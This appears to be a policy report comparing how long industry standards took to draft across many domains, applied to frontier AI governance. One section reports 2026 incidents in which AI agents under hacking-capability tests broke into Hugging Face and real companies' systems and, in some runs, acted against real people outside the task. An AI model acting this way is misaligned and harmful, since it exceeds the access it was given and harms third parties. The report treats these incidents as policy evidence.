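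New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

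The Illinois audits will create the most direct need for a common standard. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests its framework promised, but needs something outside the framework to judge whether those were the right tests or whether the threshold was low enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same distinction between compliance and adequacy. It argues that the three state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks, partly because developers can revise their own commitments whenever they like.

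ARI wants a federal regulator to write the minimum standards. Developers would contribute evidence but not draft the text. ARI also wants government examiners to check every developer at first, because it sees no healthy market of independent auditors yet. A private standard such as INCITS 594202x would give the companies more influence over the minimum, so ARI's objection applies to private standard-setting as well as to the state laws. The argument for giving companies this influence is that they have most of the expertise, and ARI accepts that this entitles them to be heard.

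In Europe the law has reduced the pressure for standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems but not on general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that it had decided to see how the Code of Practice worked first, which could leave companies without standards until at least 2030. A standard based on several years of use should be better than one written now. In the meantime developers have less legal certainty, because the Code does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The Code was also drafted in nine months and may have to serve for five years or more.

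### What the security incidents changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at AISI, which had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside the task.

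These incidents exposed a weakness in the design of most frameworks. Many of their safeguards apply when a developer releases a model, but here the harm came from testing whether a model was dangerous, before any decision about release had been made.

The organisations that ran the tests made the quickest changes. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reviewed their design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. These measures are one institute's practice, which other testers can copy but don't have to.

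On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, to put controls in place against unauthorised hacking, and to have outside auditors and a board committee review the results. The text has no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he said the companies would be policing each other. Like the auditors in Illinois, the promised auditors will have no agreed standard to apply.

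The incidents probably added urgency to the White House agreement, but they did not start it. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported on 2 July that the government was already negotiating with developers after an executive order in June. Britain's response is more clearly connected to the summer's events. In September the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and sets out the practices AISI considers most urgent. AISI hopes this work will later inform formal standards and does not intend to impose requirements. According to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to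 track*, OpenAI released its own proposal for international standards on 21 September, including new ways to track misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.

All three formal projects began before the incidents, and there is no public sign that any has changed its scope since. The INCITS framework could cover the security of testing, because it deals with cyber risks and work on it has only just begun. ISO/IEC 42119-8 is a poor fit, because it concerns text answers to prompts and the incidents came from agents acting on live networks.

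Another, more relevant SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 25870, will define the data that an AI incident report should contain, which would let officials in California and New York compare reports from different developers. ISO listed it in June 2026 at the same early stage as ISO/IEC 42119-8. Until it is finished, each state and company will have to decide for itself what an incident report must include.

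## The delays compared

Ten of the standards in the earlier sections have known start and publication dates. They took a median of three years and seven months to draft, with a range of 19 months to 12 years. Recognition lags had a similar median and a wider range. Both medians rise when unfinished projects are included.

### The cases side by side

Intervals in the table are rounded to the nearest month. Where the records do not separate recognition lag from drafting time, the table gives one total for both.

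| Risk | Standard and body | Recognition lag | Drafting time | In-force lag | Form of first text | Certifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Statement 133, FASB | Unknown | 145 | 24 | Disclosure | Audit |
| Stock options | Statement 123, FASB | 16 | 139 | 2 | Disclosure | Audit |
| Crypto assets | ASU 2023-08, FASB | 65 | 19 | 12 | Accounting value | Audit |
| Environmental credits | Topic 818, FASB | 228 | 48 | 19 | Accounting value | Audit |
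| Climate | IFRS S2, ISSB | 71 | 20 | 6 | Disclosure | Audit |
| Card theft | PCI DSS, card networks | Total 66 | – | 6 | Required measures | Yes |
| Information security | ISO/IEC 27001 | Total 145 | – | None | Guidance | Yes |
| Tampered software | SLSA, Open Source Security Foundation | 1 | 22 | None | Required measures | Checkable |
| Insecure digital products | EN 40000-1-2, CEN and CENELEC | 42 | 20 | 13 | Management system | Checkable |
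| Factory labour | SA8000, SAI | Total 14 | – | None | Management system with limits | Yes |
| Social responsibility | ISO 26000 | 30 | 70 | None | Guidance | No |
| Workplace safety | ISO 45001 | 200 | 57 | 42 | Management system | Yes |
| AI in general | ISO/IEC 42001 | Total 72 | – | None | Guidance | Yes |
| High-risk AI | EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC | 39 | 38 | 17 | Management system | Checkable |
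| Modern slavery | ISO 37200 | 108 | Open at 36 | – | Guidance | No |
| Testing of generative AI | ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Unknown | Open at 9 | – | Test methods | – |
| Frontier AI | INCITS 594202x | 25 | Open at 6 | – | Framework | – |
| Emission rights | None, IASB | Open at 283 | – | – | Withdrawn | – |

In the last column, "Yes" means that outside assessors certify companies against the standard, "Audit" means that accountants can check the reported figures, and "Checkable" means that a customer or regulator can check a company against the requirements.

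The stock-option row covers only the first project, which ended in a disclosure rule. The derivatives row measures the time to the fair-value rule, although FASB had already required disclosure after 46 months. Both emissions rows leave out the joint work that FASB and the IASB set aside in 2010. The two ISO recognition lags, 30 and 200 months, are approximate because their starting points are known only to the year. The table omits the Bangladesh Accord because it is a contract, and the EU's Code of Practice because a regulator commissioned it.

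### Medians, and projects that are still open

The ten drafting times are 19, 20, 20, 22, 38, 48, 57, 70, 139 and 145 months, with a median of 43. The eleven completed recognition lags are 1, 16, 25, 30, 39, 42, 65, 71, 108, 200 and 228 months, with a median of 42. Adding the IASB's emission-rights lag as a twelfth case, and counting it as the longest, raises the median lag to 53.5 months.

Nine of the 14 published standards have an in-force date, with lags of 2, 6, 6, 12, 13, 17, 19, 24 and 42 months and a median of 13. Three of those dates fall in December 2027, so lawmakers or FASB could still move them. The climate figure is for Turkey, and few other countries matched it. The other five standards have no in-force date. Counting their lags as longer than all nine others raises the median to 21.5 months.

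The combined recognition lag and drafting time is known, at least as a minimum, for all 14 published standards. The median is seven years and three months, and the range is from 14 months for SA8000 to 23 years for environmental credits.

Open projects are hardest to handle when comparing drafting times. The simplest method is to rank them as slower than every finished project. Including the three open projects in the table gives 13 drafting times, with a median of 57 months. This method overcorrects, because a project that opened in June 2026 may still finish quickly.

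The Kaplan–Meier method, used in medical trials where some patients are still alive when the study ends, counts each open project only up to the last date on which anyone observed it. Two of the open projects were younger than 19 months, the shortest time any project took to finish, so they drop out before the first standard appears. Of the other 11 projects, four produced a standard by month 22, which leaves 64% unpublished. The modern slavery project drops out at month 36, when its status was last on record. One of the remaining six published at month 38 and one of the remaining five at month 48, which brings the unpublished share to 64% × 5/6 × 4/5, or 42%. The share first falls below half at month 48, so the median time to publication is four years.

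The table also makes the European committees look faster than they were. EN 18286 was the first standard to come out of the Commission's AI request, and at least five other drafts under that request were still open after 41 months.

| Treatment of open projects | Projects | Median drafting time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10 | 43 months |
| Rank the three in the table as slowest | 13 | 57 months |
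| Rank those and five AI Act drafts as slowest | 18 | 142 months |
| Kaplan–Meier, with the three in the table | 13 | 48 months |
| Kaplan–Meier, with those and five AI Act drafts | 18 | 57 months |

The 142-month figure comes from ranking eight unfinished projects as slower than every finished one, so it is a poor basis for planning. The five AI Act drafts come from one committee and share its problems, so they are not independent evidence. A fair estimate from the remaining evidence is four to five years.

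Four of the finished projects took 19 to 22 months, and the rest took at least 38. The four fast ones all started in 2021 or later, but that may not mean standard-setting has sped up. Slower projects from the same period are still open, and a project that began in 2022 can be in the finished group only if it took less than five years.

### The climate standard as a test of starting points

IFRS S2 shows how much the choice of starting point can change a single case. Each of four defensible figures answers a different question:

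| Clock starts | Years to June 2023 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISSB announced, November 2021 | 1.6 | How long does a new board need when it already has a draft? |
| Working group formed, March 2021 | 2.3 | How long does it take to merge existing texts into one? |
| TCFD created, December 2015 | 7.5 | How long after an official call does a checkable standard appear? |
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol begun, 1998 | About 25 | How long does a field need to get from no common measurement to a common rule? |

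The 25-year delay is the closest match for a risk that nobody can yet measure, while the 1.6-year delay fits a risk for which companies already use similar methods and only need an authority to choose among them.

Replacing 20 months with 25 years in the list of drafting times raises the median from 43 to 52.5 months and the mean from 58 to 86. The median is the safer summary, but it can shift sharply when a case falls near the gap in the middle of the list. If the stock-options row used FASB's second project, which took 21 months, the median would drop from 43 to 30 months. Using the 46 months to FASB's first derivatives disclosures would lower it from 43 to 42.

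### European averages

Figures for all the standards a body produces avoid the problem of hand-picking. In a March 2026 dialogue between members of the European Parliament and Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, eight years came up as the average time for a European standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* disputes that figure with data for 2024. Ordinary standards that the European bodies wrote themselves took 2.6 years to draft, and harmonised ones took 3.1. Among standards based on ISO or IEC texts, ordinary ones took 2.7 years and harmonised ones took 4.4.

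The whole route to the Official Journal took 6.1 years on average. The Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a set of slides the Council presidency circulated to national officials, divides this time into phases and compares it with estimates for the years before a 2012 regulation reformed the system. The last column adds EN 18286.

| Phase, in years | Before the 2012 regulation | 2024 average | EN 18286 |
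|---|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares and adopts the request | 0.8–1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Bodies accept it and draft the standard | 3.3–5.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Bodies submit it and the Commission cites it | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 9.5–11.8 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

Most of the time saved since the regulation has been in the stages after drafting. Drafting took 3.1 years on average in 2024, within the earlier estimates of 2.9 to 5 years, and the Commission now takes longer to prepare its requests. The Commission concluded in its evaluation that the system is still much too slow. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission proposed changes in October 2026 to speed it up.

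Describing the 6.1 years as the time "from request to citation" can mislead, because the figure includes the 1.7 years that the Commission spends preparing the request. From the adopted request onwards, the average is 4.4 years, and EN 18286 took 3.4, one year less. Comparing its 3.4 years with the full 6.1 would make it look almost twice as fast as normal.

Nearly all of that year came from the final phase. The committee drafted EN 18286 at an almost average pace, but its reference took effect in the Official Journal 94 days after adoption, about a quarter of the usual time. The Commission has become faster generally. CEN-CENELEC puts the Commission's average citation time in 2026 at 0.7 years, and CEN and CENELEC now offer standards for citation as soon as they publish them instead of every quarter. EN 18286 was still faster than that average. The 1.0 years in the first row is the least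 comparable figure because it runs from the release of a draft request and leaves out any earlier preparation.

Measured the same way, EN 40000-1-2 took 1.6 years from the bodies' acceptance of the Cyber Resilience Act request to publication. That is less than the average for both harmonised standards (3.1 years) and ordinary ones (2.6 years). The ordinary average is arguably the better comparison, since there are no plans to cite EN 40000-1-2.

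### ISO's tracks and its deadline

ISO asks each project to choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months. Most of the projects proposed in June 2026 chose 36 months, including one on a health coach that uses generative AI and another on a register of AI models (ISO, 2026). Some chose 24 months and a few chose 18. These are planned times, and committees often miss them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), gives 18 to 36 months as the usual time from proposal to publication. That range matches ISO's schedules, which suggests that it also describes planned times.

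The closest figure to an average of actual development times is CEN-CENELEC's 2.7 years for ordinary European standards based on international texts. That is within the 36-month track, but most such texts cover subjects like test methods and machine parts. The table includes three ISO projects on social or labour risks with known start dates, and none finished within 36 months. Social responsibility took 70 months, workplace safety took 57, and the modern slavery project was still unfinished at 36.

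ISO once cancelled unfinished projects after seven years, and later after five. The current limit of 36 months, or 48 with an extension, took effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a commentary by a long-standing committee member. ISO 26000 and ISO 45001 both took longer than this limit allows. Cancelling such projects will make the average finished ISO standard look quicker, even if committees work at the same speed.

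### Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols that computers use to exchange data, including those for web pages and email. It publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs, a series that also includes advice and reports. Anyone can post a draft, and the IETF keeps dated records of every version, so outsiders can measure its pace more easily than ISO's.

McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, analysed 5,707 RFCs published since 2001. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days (1.3 years) in 2001 to 1,170 days (3.2 years) in 2020. The typical document did not get longer, but it went through more drafts. Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, found a similar delay in a random sample of RFCs approved that year. They took an average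 of three years and four months, including two years and ten months in a working group.

Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, puts the time at six to eight years, about four times as long as 20 years earlier. Huston's slides give no method for this figure, and the two studies with a stated method agree with each other, so about three years is the better estimate for RFCs published around 2020. Huston agrees with McQuistin and colleagues that the process has slowed a great deal. The process for European harmonised standards sped up over much of the same period, mainly because citation became faster.

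The IETF also keeps the best record of drafts that were never finished. Huston counts 39,719 drafts since June 1989 and 8,225 RFCs, a success rate of 21%. The drafts in the repository in February 2024 were 825 days old on average, and one had been there for more than 22 years. Since most drafts never become RFCs, there is no median time to publication across all drafts. Many drafts were one person's idea that no working group took up, so the success rate for adopted drafts is presumably much higher.

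The IETF's times also start earlier than ISO's, at the first posted draft rather than at project approval. The difference between the IETF's 3.2 years and CEN-CENELEC's 2.6 is therefore smaller than it looks.

### Which forms came first

Few of the 14 published standards began with the strictest kind of requirement. Three started with guidance, five with rules on what companies report or how they value it, and four with management systems. PCI DSS and SLSA prescribed specific measures from the beginning. Only SA8000 set limits on outcomes in its first text, such as a maximum working week of 48 hours.

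A stricter text often came long after the first. The table compares the first text with the one that made it a firmer obligation. The information security row covers only the ISO and IEC versions.

| Subject | First text | Stricter text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Risk guidance, February 2023 | Certifiable requirements, December 2023 | 10 months |
| Information security | Code of practice, December 2000 | Certifiable requirements, October 2005 | 58 months |
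| Climate | TCFD recommendations, June 2017 | IFRS S2, June 2023 | 72 months |
| Derivatives | Disclosure in the notes, March 1990 | Fair value on the balance sheet, June 1998 | 99 months |
| Stock options | Disclosure in the notes, October 1995 | Compulsory expense, December 2004 | 110 months |
| Social responsibility | Guidance, November 2010 | None from ISO | Open at 193 months |

The median gap for the five completed pairs is six years, or just over seven if social responsibility is added as the longest gap. AI is the exception, with ten months between guidance and requirements, though ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limits. The comparison includes only subjects that began with a weak text, so it leaves out cases such as crypto assets, which went straight to a fair-value rule.

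AI standards have mostly moved from definitions to processes. ISO and IEC first published definitions, risk guidance and ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025 they added a method for assessing an AI system's effects and rules on the competence of auditors, both of which ITU lists. Companies could therefore seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before there was an agreed standard for the people granting them. Climate reporting had a similar gap of 17 months between IFRS S2 and ISSA 5000. The European draft on accuracy and robustness, the one most likely to specify how well an AI system must perform, is still open. Technical formats can come much earlier because they only need engineers to agree on how parts connect. For example, ITU's framework for machine learning in telephone networks dates from 2019.

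### What so few cases can support

The ten finished drafting times have a median of 43 months, but even if they were a random sample, they would be too few to distinguish a typical drafting time of two years from one of ten. Each randomly chosen project would have an even chance of falling on either side of the true median. The range from the second-shortest time to the second-longest, 20 to 139 months, would miss that median only if at least nine of the ten fell on the same side, which has a probability of 22 in 1,024, or about 2%.

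The cases are not a random sample either. They were chosen because they resemble frontier AI in some way and left enough records to date them, and both criteria favour prominent, contested subjects. Four of the ten drafting times, including the two longest, come from FASB, and without those four the median is 30 months. The projects also drew on one another's work. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 reused the structure of the information security standard. The body-wide averages, some of which cover thousands of standards, have the opposite weakness, because most of those standards concern matters that few people outside the industry would argue about.

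For these reasons the sample cannot give the probability that a new project will finish by a particular year, and it gives almost no information about how often projects fail. It also cannot separate the effect of a body's procedures from the difficulty of its subject, since no two bodies wrote the same standard from the same starting point. It does give some idea of which timetables have precedents. Drafting took under two years in four cases, but only SA8000 and SLSA were published less than five years after the first authoritative call, and no national standards body had a vote on either.

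## What slowed the standards and what sped them up

Consensus gives every important interest some power to delay a text, so a committee can stay stuck long after its drafters have settled the technical questions. Of the ten cases with known drafting times, the three that faced organised opposition from the companies that would pay took 70, 139 and 145 months, while the other seven took at most 57 months. The other causes of delay mostly explain why a project started late or produced a weaker text. Of the factors that sped standards up, an existing text to copy helped most often, but it saved writing time and did little to settle disputes.

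### Delay as a contest over who gives in

Economists call this kind of deadlock a war of attrition. Suppose the committee for battery warehouses must choose between a fire test from firm A and one from firm B. Each firm's products already pass its own test, so it gains v if the other firm gives in and nothing if it gives in itself. Until one does, each pays c per month in staff time, travel and postponed sales.

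In a contest that lasts, neither firm can plan to give in on a fixed date. If A were certain to give in after 20 months, it would pay for 20 months and then lose, so it would do better to give in at once. Each firm must therefore leave its timing to chance, which it will do only if holding out a little longer is worth exactly as much as giving in now.

A loses c × dt by holding out for a short time dt. If B gives in at a rate of λ per month, the chance that B does so in that time is λ × dt, and A then gains v. The loss equals the expected gain when c × dt = λ × v × dt, which gives λ = c/v. B faces the same calculation, so A also gives in at the rate c/v.

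Either firm can end the contest, so it ends at a combined rate of 2c/v per month. The average wait for an event with a constant rate is one divided by that rate, so the expected delay is v/(2c) months. Levin (2004) derives the rates in the same way in the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*.

If winning is worth $12 million and each month of deadlock costs each firm $0.5 million, each firm gives in at a rate of one in 24 per month. The combined rate is one in 12, so the average delay is 12 months, and the chance of a deadlock lasting more than two years is about 14%. Each firm spends an average of $6 million for an even chance of winning $12 million, so together they spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. The average delay doubles if the prize doubles and halves if the monthly cost doubles.

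Now suppose winning is worth $5 million to A and $10 million to B, and each month of holding out costs each firm $1 million. Each firm has to give in at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between giving in and holding out, so A gives in at 10% a month and B at 20%. A then wins two times out of three, although it has less to gain. Levin finds this odd and suggests that A giving in immediately may be more realistic. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) proved that the game always has solutions in which one side gives in immediately.

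A version of the model in Levin's notes is closer to disputes about risk. In it, each firm has a small chance of being one that gains from delay and will never give in. A company that would rather have no rule fits this description, because it saves money for as long as the committee argues.

### When the better proposal can hold out longer

In the simple model, delay achieves nothing because chance decides who wins. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2012) changed two assumptions. Each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. The loser also benefits from the standard, though less than the winner, and both benefit more if the standard is good. Delay costs them money because those benefits arrive later.

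The firm with the better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer and wins. The length of the delay depends on vested interest, which is the winner's share minus the loser's, divided by the loser's. With no vested interest there is no delay, because both firms want the better standard and the one with the weaker proposal gives in at once.

Suppose that a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that firms discount the future at 10% a year, and that the winner's share is twice the loser's. A firm whose proposal has quality q then gives in after −10 × ln(1 − q²) years. If the two proposals have qualities of 0.5 and 0.8, the firm with the weaker one gives in after about 35 months. If the winner's share is only a tenth larger than the loser's, that firm gives in after about three and a half months. If the winner's share is again twice the loser's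 but the qualities are 0.2 and 0.8, it gives in after about five months. Delays are therefore longest when both proposals are good, even though the choice between them matters least then.

A neutral committee member can improve on this by waiting a while and then picking one of the remaining proposals at random. The table compares three rules, using the same numbers, by the average quality of the chosen standard, discounted for the wait.

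| Rule | Average discounted quality |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin on the first day | 0.50 |
| Let the firms fight to the end | 0.53 |
| Wait 14 months, then toss a coin | 0.57 |

Farrell and Simcoe use the coin-tossing neutral member to stand for a government that will decide on a fixed date, voters with no stake in either proposal, or a customer large enough to choose for everyone. They say firms don't pay each other to agree because payments between competitors could break antitrust law and would encourage firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of being bought off.

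### Evidence from internet standards

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) used the IETF's public archive to test whether commercial interests slow consensus. The American Economic Review published the study in 2012, but the estimates below come from the 2010 draft. As the internet became a business, the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

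Standards took longer to produce over this period, but that could be because the IETF was growing and the technology was becoming more complicated. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing. These documents go through the same steps, often in the same working group, but nobody gains much by blocking them. The data cover 2,601 proposals from 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured how commercial each group was by the share of company and network addresses on its mailing list, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

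Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points, which added roughly eight months. The average standard took 774 days. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he corrects for the possibility that authors downgraded contested standards to unendorsed documents.

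Two other results fit the idea that firms were fighting over gains. The effect was largest for technologies closest to new products, such as applications, and near zero in some other areas. Standards with an author from a university or non-profit took about five months longer than others, again relative to unendorsed documents. Simcoe attributes the delay to these authors having less to trade, since they had few patents to license and no position on other committees.

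Conflict was still the smaller part of the slowdown. The time needed to finish a standard grew by 49 days a year, compared with 31 for the unendorsed documents, so more than a third of the trend was specific to standards. Procedure matters too. Farrell and Simcoe report that the IEC, ISO's sister body, took 87 months on average to develop a standard, according to its 1991 annual report. By 1999, after industry asked for faster work, it was finishing a fifth of its standards in under three years.

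The IETF result of eight months probably understates how long companies would resist a standard on risk. Nearly all companies that write internet protocols want a protocol of some kind because their products must connect, but companies facing a rule on risk may want none.

### Five causes of delay

The table shows which conditions were present for each of the ten standards with known drafting times. These are judgements made with the outcomes already known, so the patterns are suggestive at best. The table omits access to the agenda because that affects the time before drafting.

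| Standard | Months to draft | Payers organised against it | Measurement in dispute | Government had to act first | Rival body | Text to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASU 2023-08, crypto assets | 19 | No | No | No | No | No |
| IFRS S2, climate | 20 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| EN 40000-1-2, digital products | 20 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SLSA, software supply chains | 22 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
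| EN 18286, high-risk AI | 38 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Topic 818, environmental credits | 48 | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| ISO 45001, workplace safety | 57 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 26000, social responsibility | 70 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Statement 123, stock options | 139 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Statement 133, derivatives | 145 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Getting onto the agenda took longer than drafting. In the nine of ten cases with both intervals on record, the wait for a project totaled 692 months and drafting totaled 433. Environmental credits and workplace safety account for most of the waiting. Without those two cases, waiting still makes up 45% of the total time, down from 62%.

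The same delay occurs in government. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops about how five industries had developed standards, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University co-hosted in 2022. It cites a finding that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. Identifying the need for a standard could alone take three years. But getting onto the agenda early does not guarantee a quick standard. FASB opened its stock-option project 16 months after the first call and took more than 20 years to make expensing compulsory.

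Disagreement about measurement fits some of the accounting cases better than others. FASB took 46 months to require disclosure of derivatives and 145 to require fair value, while crypto assets, which have public prices, took 19. The stock-option dispute fits less well, because the compulsory rule of 2004 was essentially the one FASB had proposed in 1993, and it was the politics that changed in between. Standards for easily measured subjects can also be slow. The newsletter adamleonsmith reports that the revision of Europe's main cement standard has been going on for over a decade, although laboratories have long known how to test cement.

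Difficult measurement can also affect a standard's form instead of its timing, as with EN 18286, which is a management-system standard. A forecast based only on dates would miss this.

Opposition from those who would bear the cost separates the slow projects from the fast ones better than any other condition in the table. This pattern also fits Levin's version of the model with firms that never give in. Technology companies saved money in every year that FASB failed to make them expense options. The pattern should be read with caution, however, because the two slowest projects also had disputed measurements, and a long project gives opponents more time to organise.

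To slow a standard, opponents also need a vote, or influence over someone who can overrule the body. Retailers complained for years about gaps in PCI DSS, but only the card networks could vote, so the complaints did not delay publication. The main opposition to ISO 45001 came from unions, whose members the standard was meant to protect. They persuaded national bodies to reject two drafts, which added about 26 months. Counting only the companies that pay to comply would miss this opposition.

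Standards that depend on government steps wait longer before drafting starts. EN 40000-1-2 had to wait almost three and a half years for the Cyber Resilience Act and the Commission's request. Once drafting started, both European standards in the table took less than the median time for the ten cases, even though lawmakers were still changing the AI Act when work on EN 18286 began. The two ISO standards in the table, which needed no government step, took longer than either.

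Overlap between rival bodies has slowed some standards and sped up others. The ILO's claim to workplace safety helped keep ISO out of the subject for almost 17 years. In information security, ISO and IEC's own guidelines gave opponents of the British text an alternative. But in climate reporting, overlap became the main argument for a single board, and the card networks, which each had their own security scheme, agreed on a joint standard.

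The important factor seems to be whether the rivals can merge. The owners of the climate frameworks could hand over their staff and texts to the IFRS Foundation. The ILO, a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, could not have merged into ISO without giving up the three-way voting structure it was defending.

### Four things that sped standards up

An existing text shortened drafting in several cases. IFRS S2, EN 40000-1-2 and SLSA all drew on earlier documents, and each took between 20 and 22 months. FASB's second stock-option project, which could reuse work from the first, took 21 months, compared with 139 for the first. The standard for crypto assets was finished just as quickly without a model text, because companies could use market prices to value them.

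An existing text is not enough if voters object to it. The British standard that became ISO/IEC 27001 existed in certifiable form for seven years and eight months before ISO and IEC adopted it, and voters rejected ISO 45001 twice even though OHSAS 18001 already existed. A standard assembled from older standards can also carry forward assumptions that nobody has checked for the new risk. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar problem with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a device faster if it closely resembles an approved one, so after many small changes, each acceptable alone, the latest device can differ greatly from the one that regulators tested.

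A few powerful buyers or networks can replace the committee. The card networks wrote PCI DSS and put it into contracts within six months. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM in computing and AT&T in telecommunications may once have held a similar position, where everyone expected them to set the standard and rivals conceded at once. Power over suppliers produces a standard only if the buyer wants one. Clothing brands had that power for decades and mostly used it to demand audits. It also does not ensure that a standard stays up to date. More than eight years passed between versions 3.0 and 4.0 of PCI DSS.

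A disaster makes it harder to keep opposing a standard. After Rana Plaza, a brand risked its reputation every week it refused to sign the Accord, and the signatories agreed within three weeks. The Enron and WorldCom scandals put similar pressure on opponents of expensing stock options. In both cases, a proposal was already finished or nearly finished. Disasters sped up standards much less when the technical work was incomplete. Derivatives losses in 1994 may have prompted FASB to hurry, but it did not issue Statement 133 until four years later.

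A disaster can also fail to produce a rule that addresses it, or produce one only years later. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed while FASB was drafting its crypto rule, but the rule does nothing to protect an exchange's customers. The fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan came seven months before Rana Plaza, but brands and unions did not extend the Accord model to Pakistan until 2023. A disaster seems to speed up a rule when it embarrasses people who can agree to one.

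Legal deadlines have the most mixed record. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was only ten weeks late. The US standards agency, NIST, published its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, a year after the executive order that called for it, while an update without the same pressure took until April 2018. But CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 more than 14 months after its original deadline, and the Commission has already extended the dates for the Cyber Resilience Act standards. The newsletter adamleonsmith also cites radio equipment, whose manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside cybersecurity assessments until the relevant European standards became available in 2025.

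Whether a deadline speeds up a standard probably depends on what happens when the date passes. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a deadline speeds up bargaining because someone else then chooses for the firms. The chairs of the Code of Practice could settle objections themselves, and NIST was the sole author of its framework. The Commission could have written specifications for the AI Act itself but did not plan to, so drafters who disagreed could expect more time. Lawmakers eventually postponed the law's date.

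### What speed may cost

One defence of slow committees is that they are good at reaching agreement. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared committees with markets in which one company moves first and others follow. Committees were slower but more likely to end with a common standard, and they did better overall even after accounting for the delay. They did better still if companies could also act alone while talks continued, much as developers of software such as SLSA can release a tool before a formal body agrees.

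Whether delay also improves quality is less certain. In Farrell and Simcoe's model it does, because firms with better proposals hold out longer. But they acknowledge that a large company may be able to wait because it needs the standard less than a small one does, and the process would then favour large companies' proposals. In earlier drafts of the IETF study, Simcoe found that later documents cited slow standards more often than quick ones. That could mean the slow standards were better, or that people argue longer over standards that are going to be important.

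The cases do not settle whether taking longer produces better standards. IFRIC 3 took about 19 months to write and failed at once, and the EU cut back its sustainability standards within three years. But Statement 133 took 12 years and still needed two rounds of substantive amendments, and ISO 26000 took nearly six years and contains nothing an auditor can check. The quick rule on crypto assets has caused little trouble so far, partly because its scope was narrow.

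Narayanan and colleagues say the non-profit that owns LEED, a private rating system for green buildings, can update it quickly because it works outside the regulatory process. Builders in North America and Europe adopted LEED widely, though no law required them to. Critics say it suits developing countries poorly, and some research has found a weaker link to environmental results than its supporters expected. Involving more countries from the start might have made it suit developing countries better, but it would have taken longer.

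Loss of legitimacy is a stronger objection than loss of quality, because people who were shut out of a decision have less reason to accept it. ISO and IEC stopped developing two AI standards jointly with the Europeans after CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025. *European standardization in flux*, a study by Hennessy and Mügge based on documents, public events and ten interviews, describes how the Commission can steer standards bodies, from persuasion and funding to the withdrawal of legal authority. In AI, Commission staff even joined working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy use of such methods could damage the standing of European standardisation as a whole.

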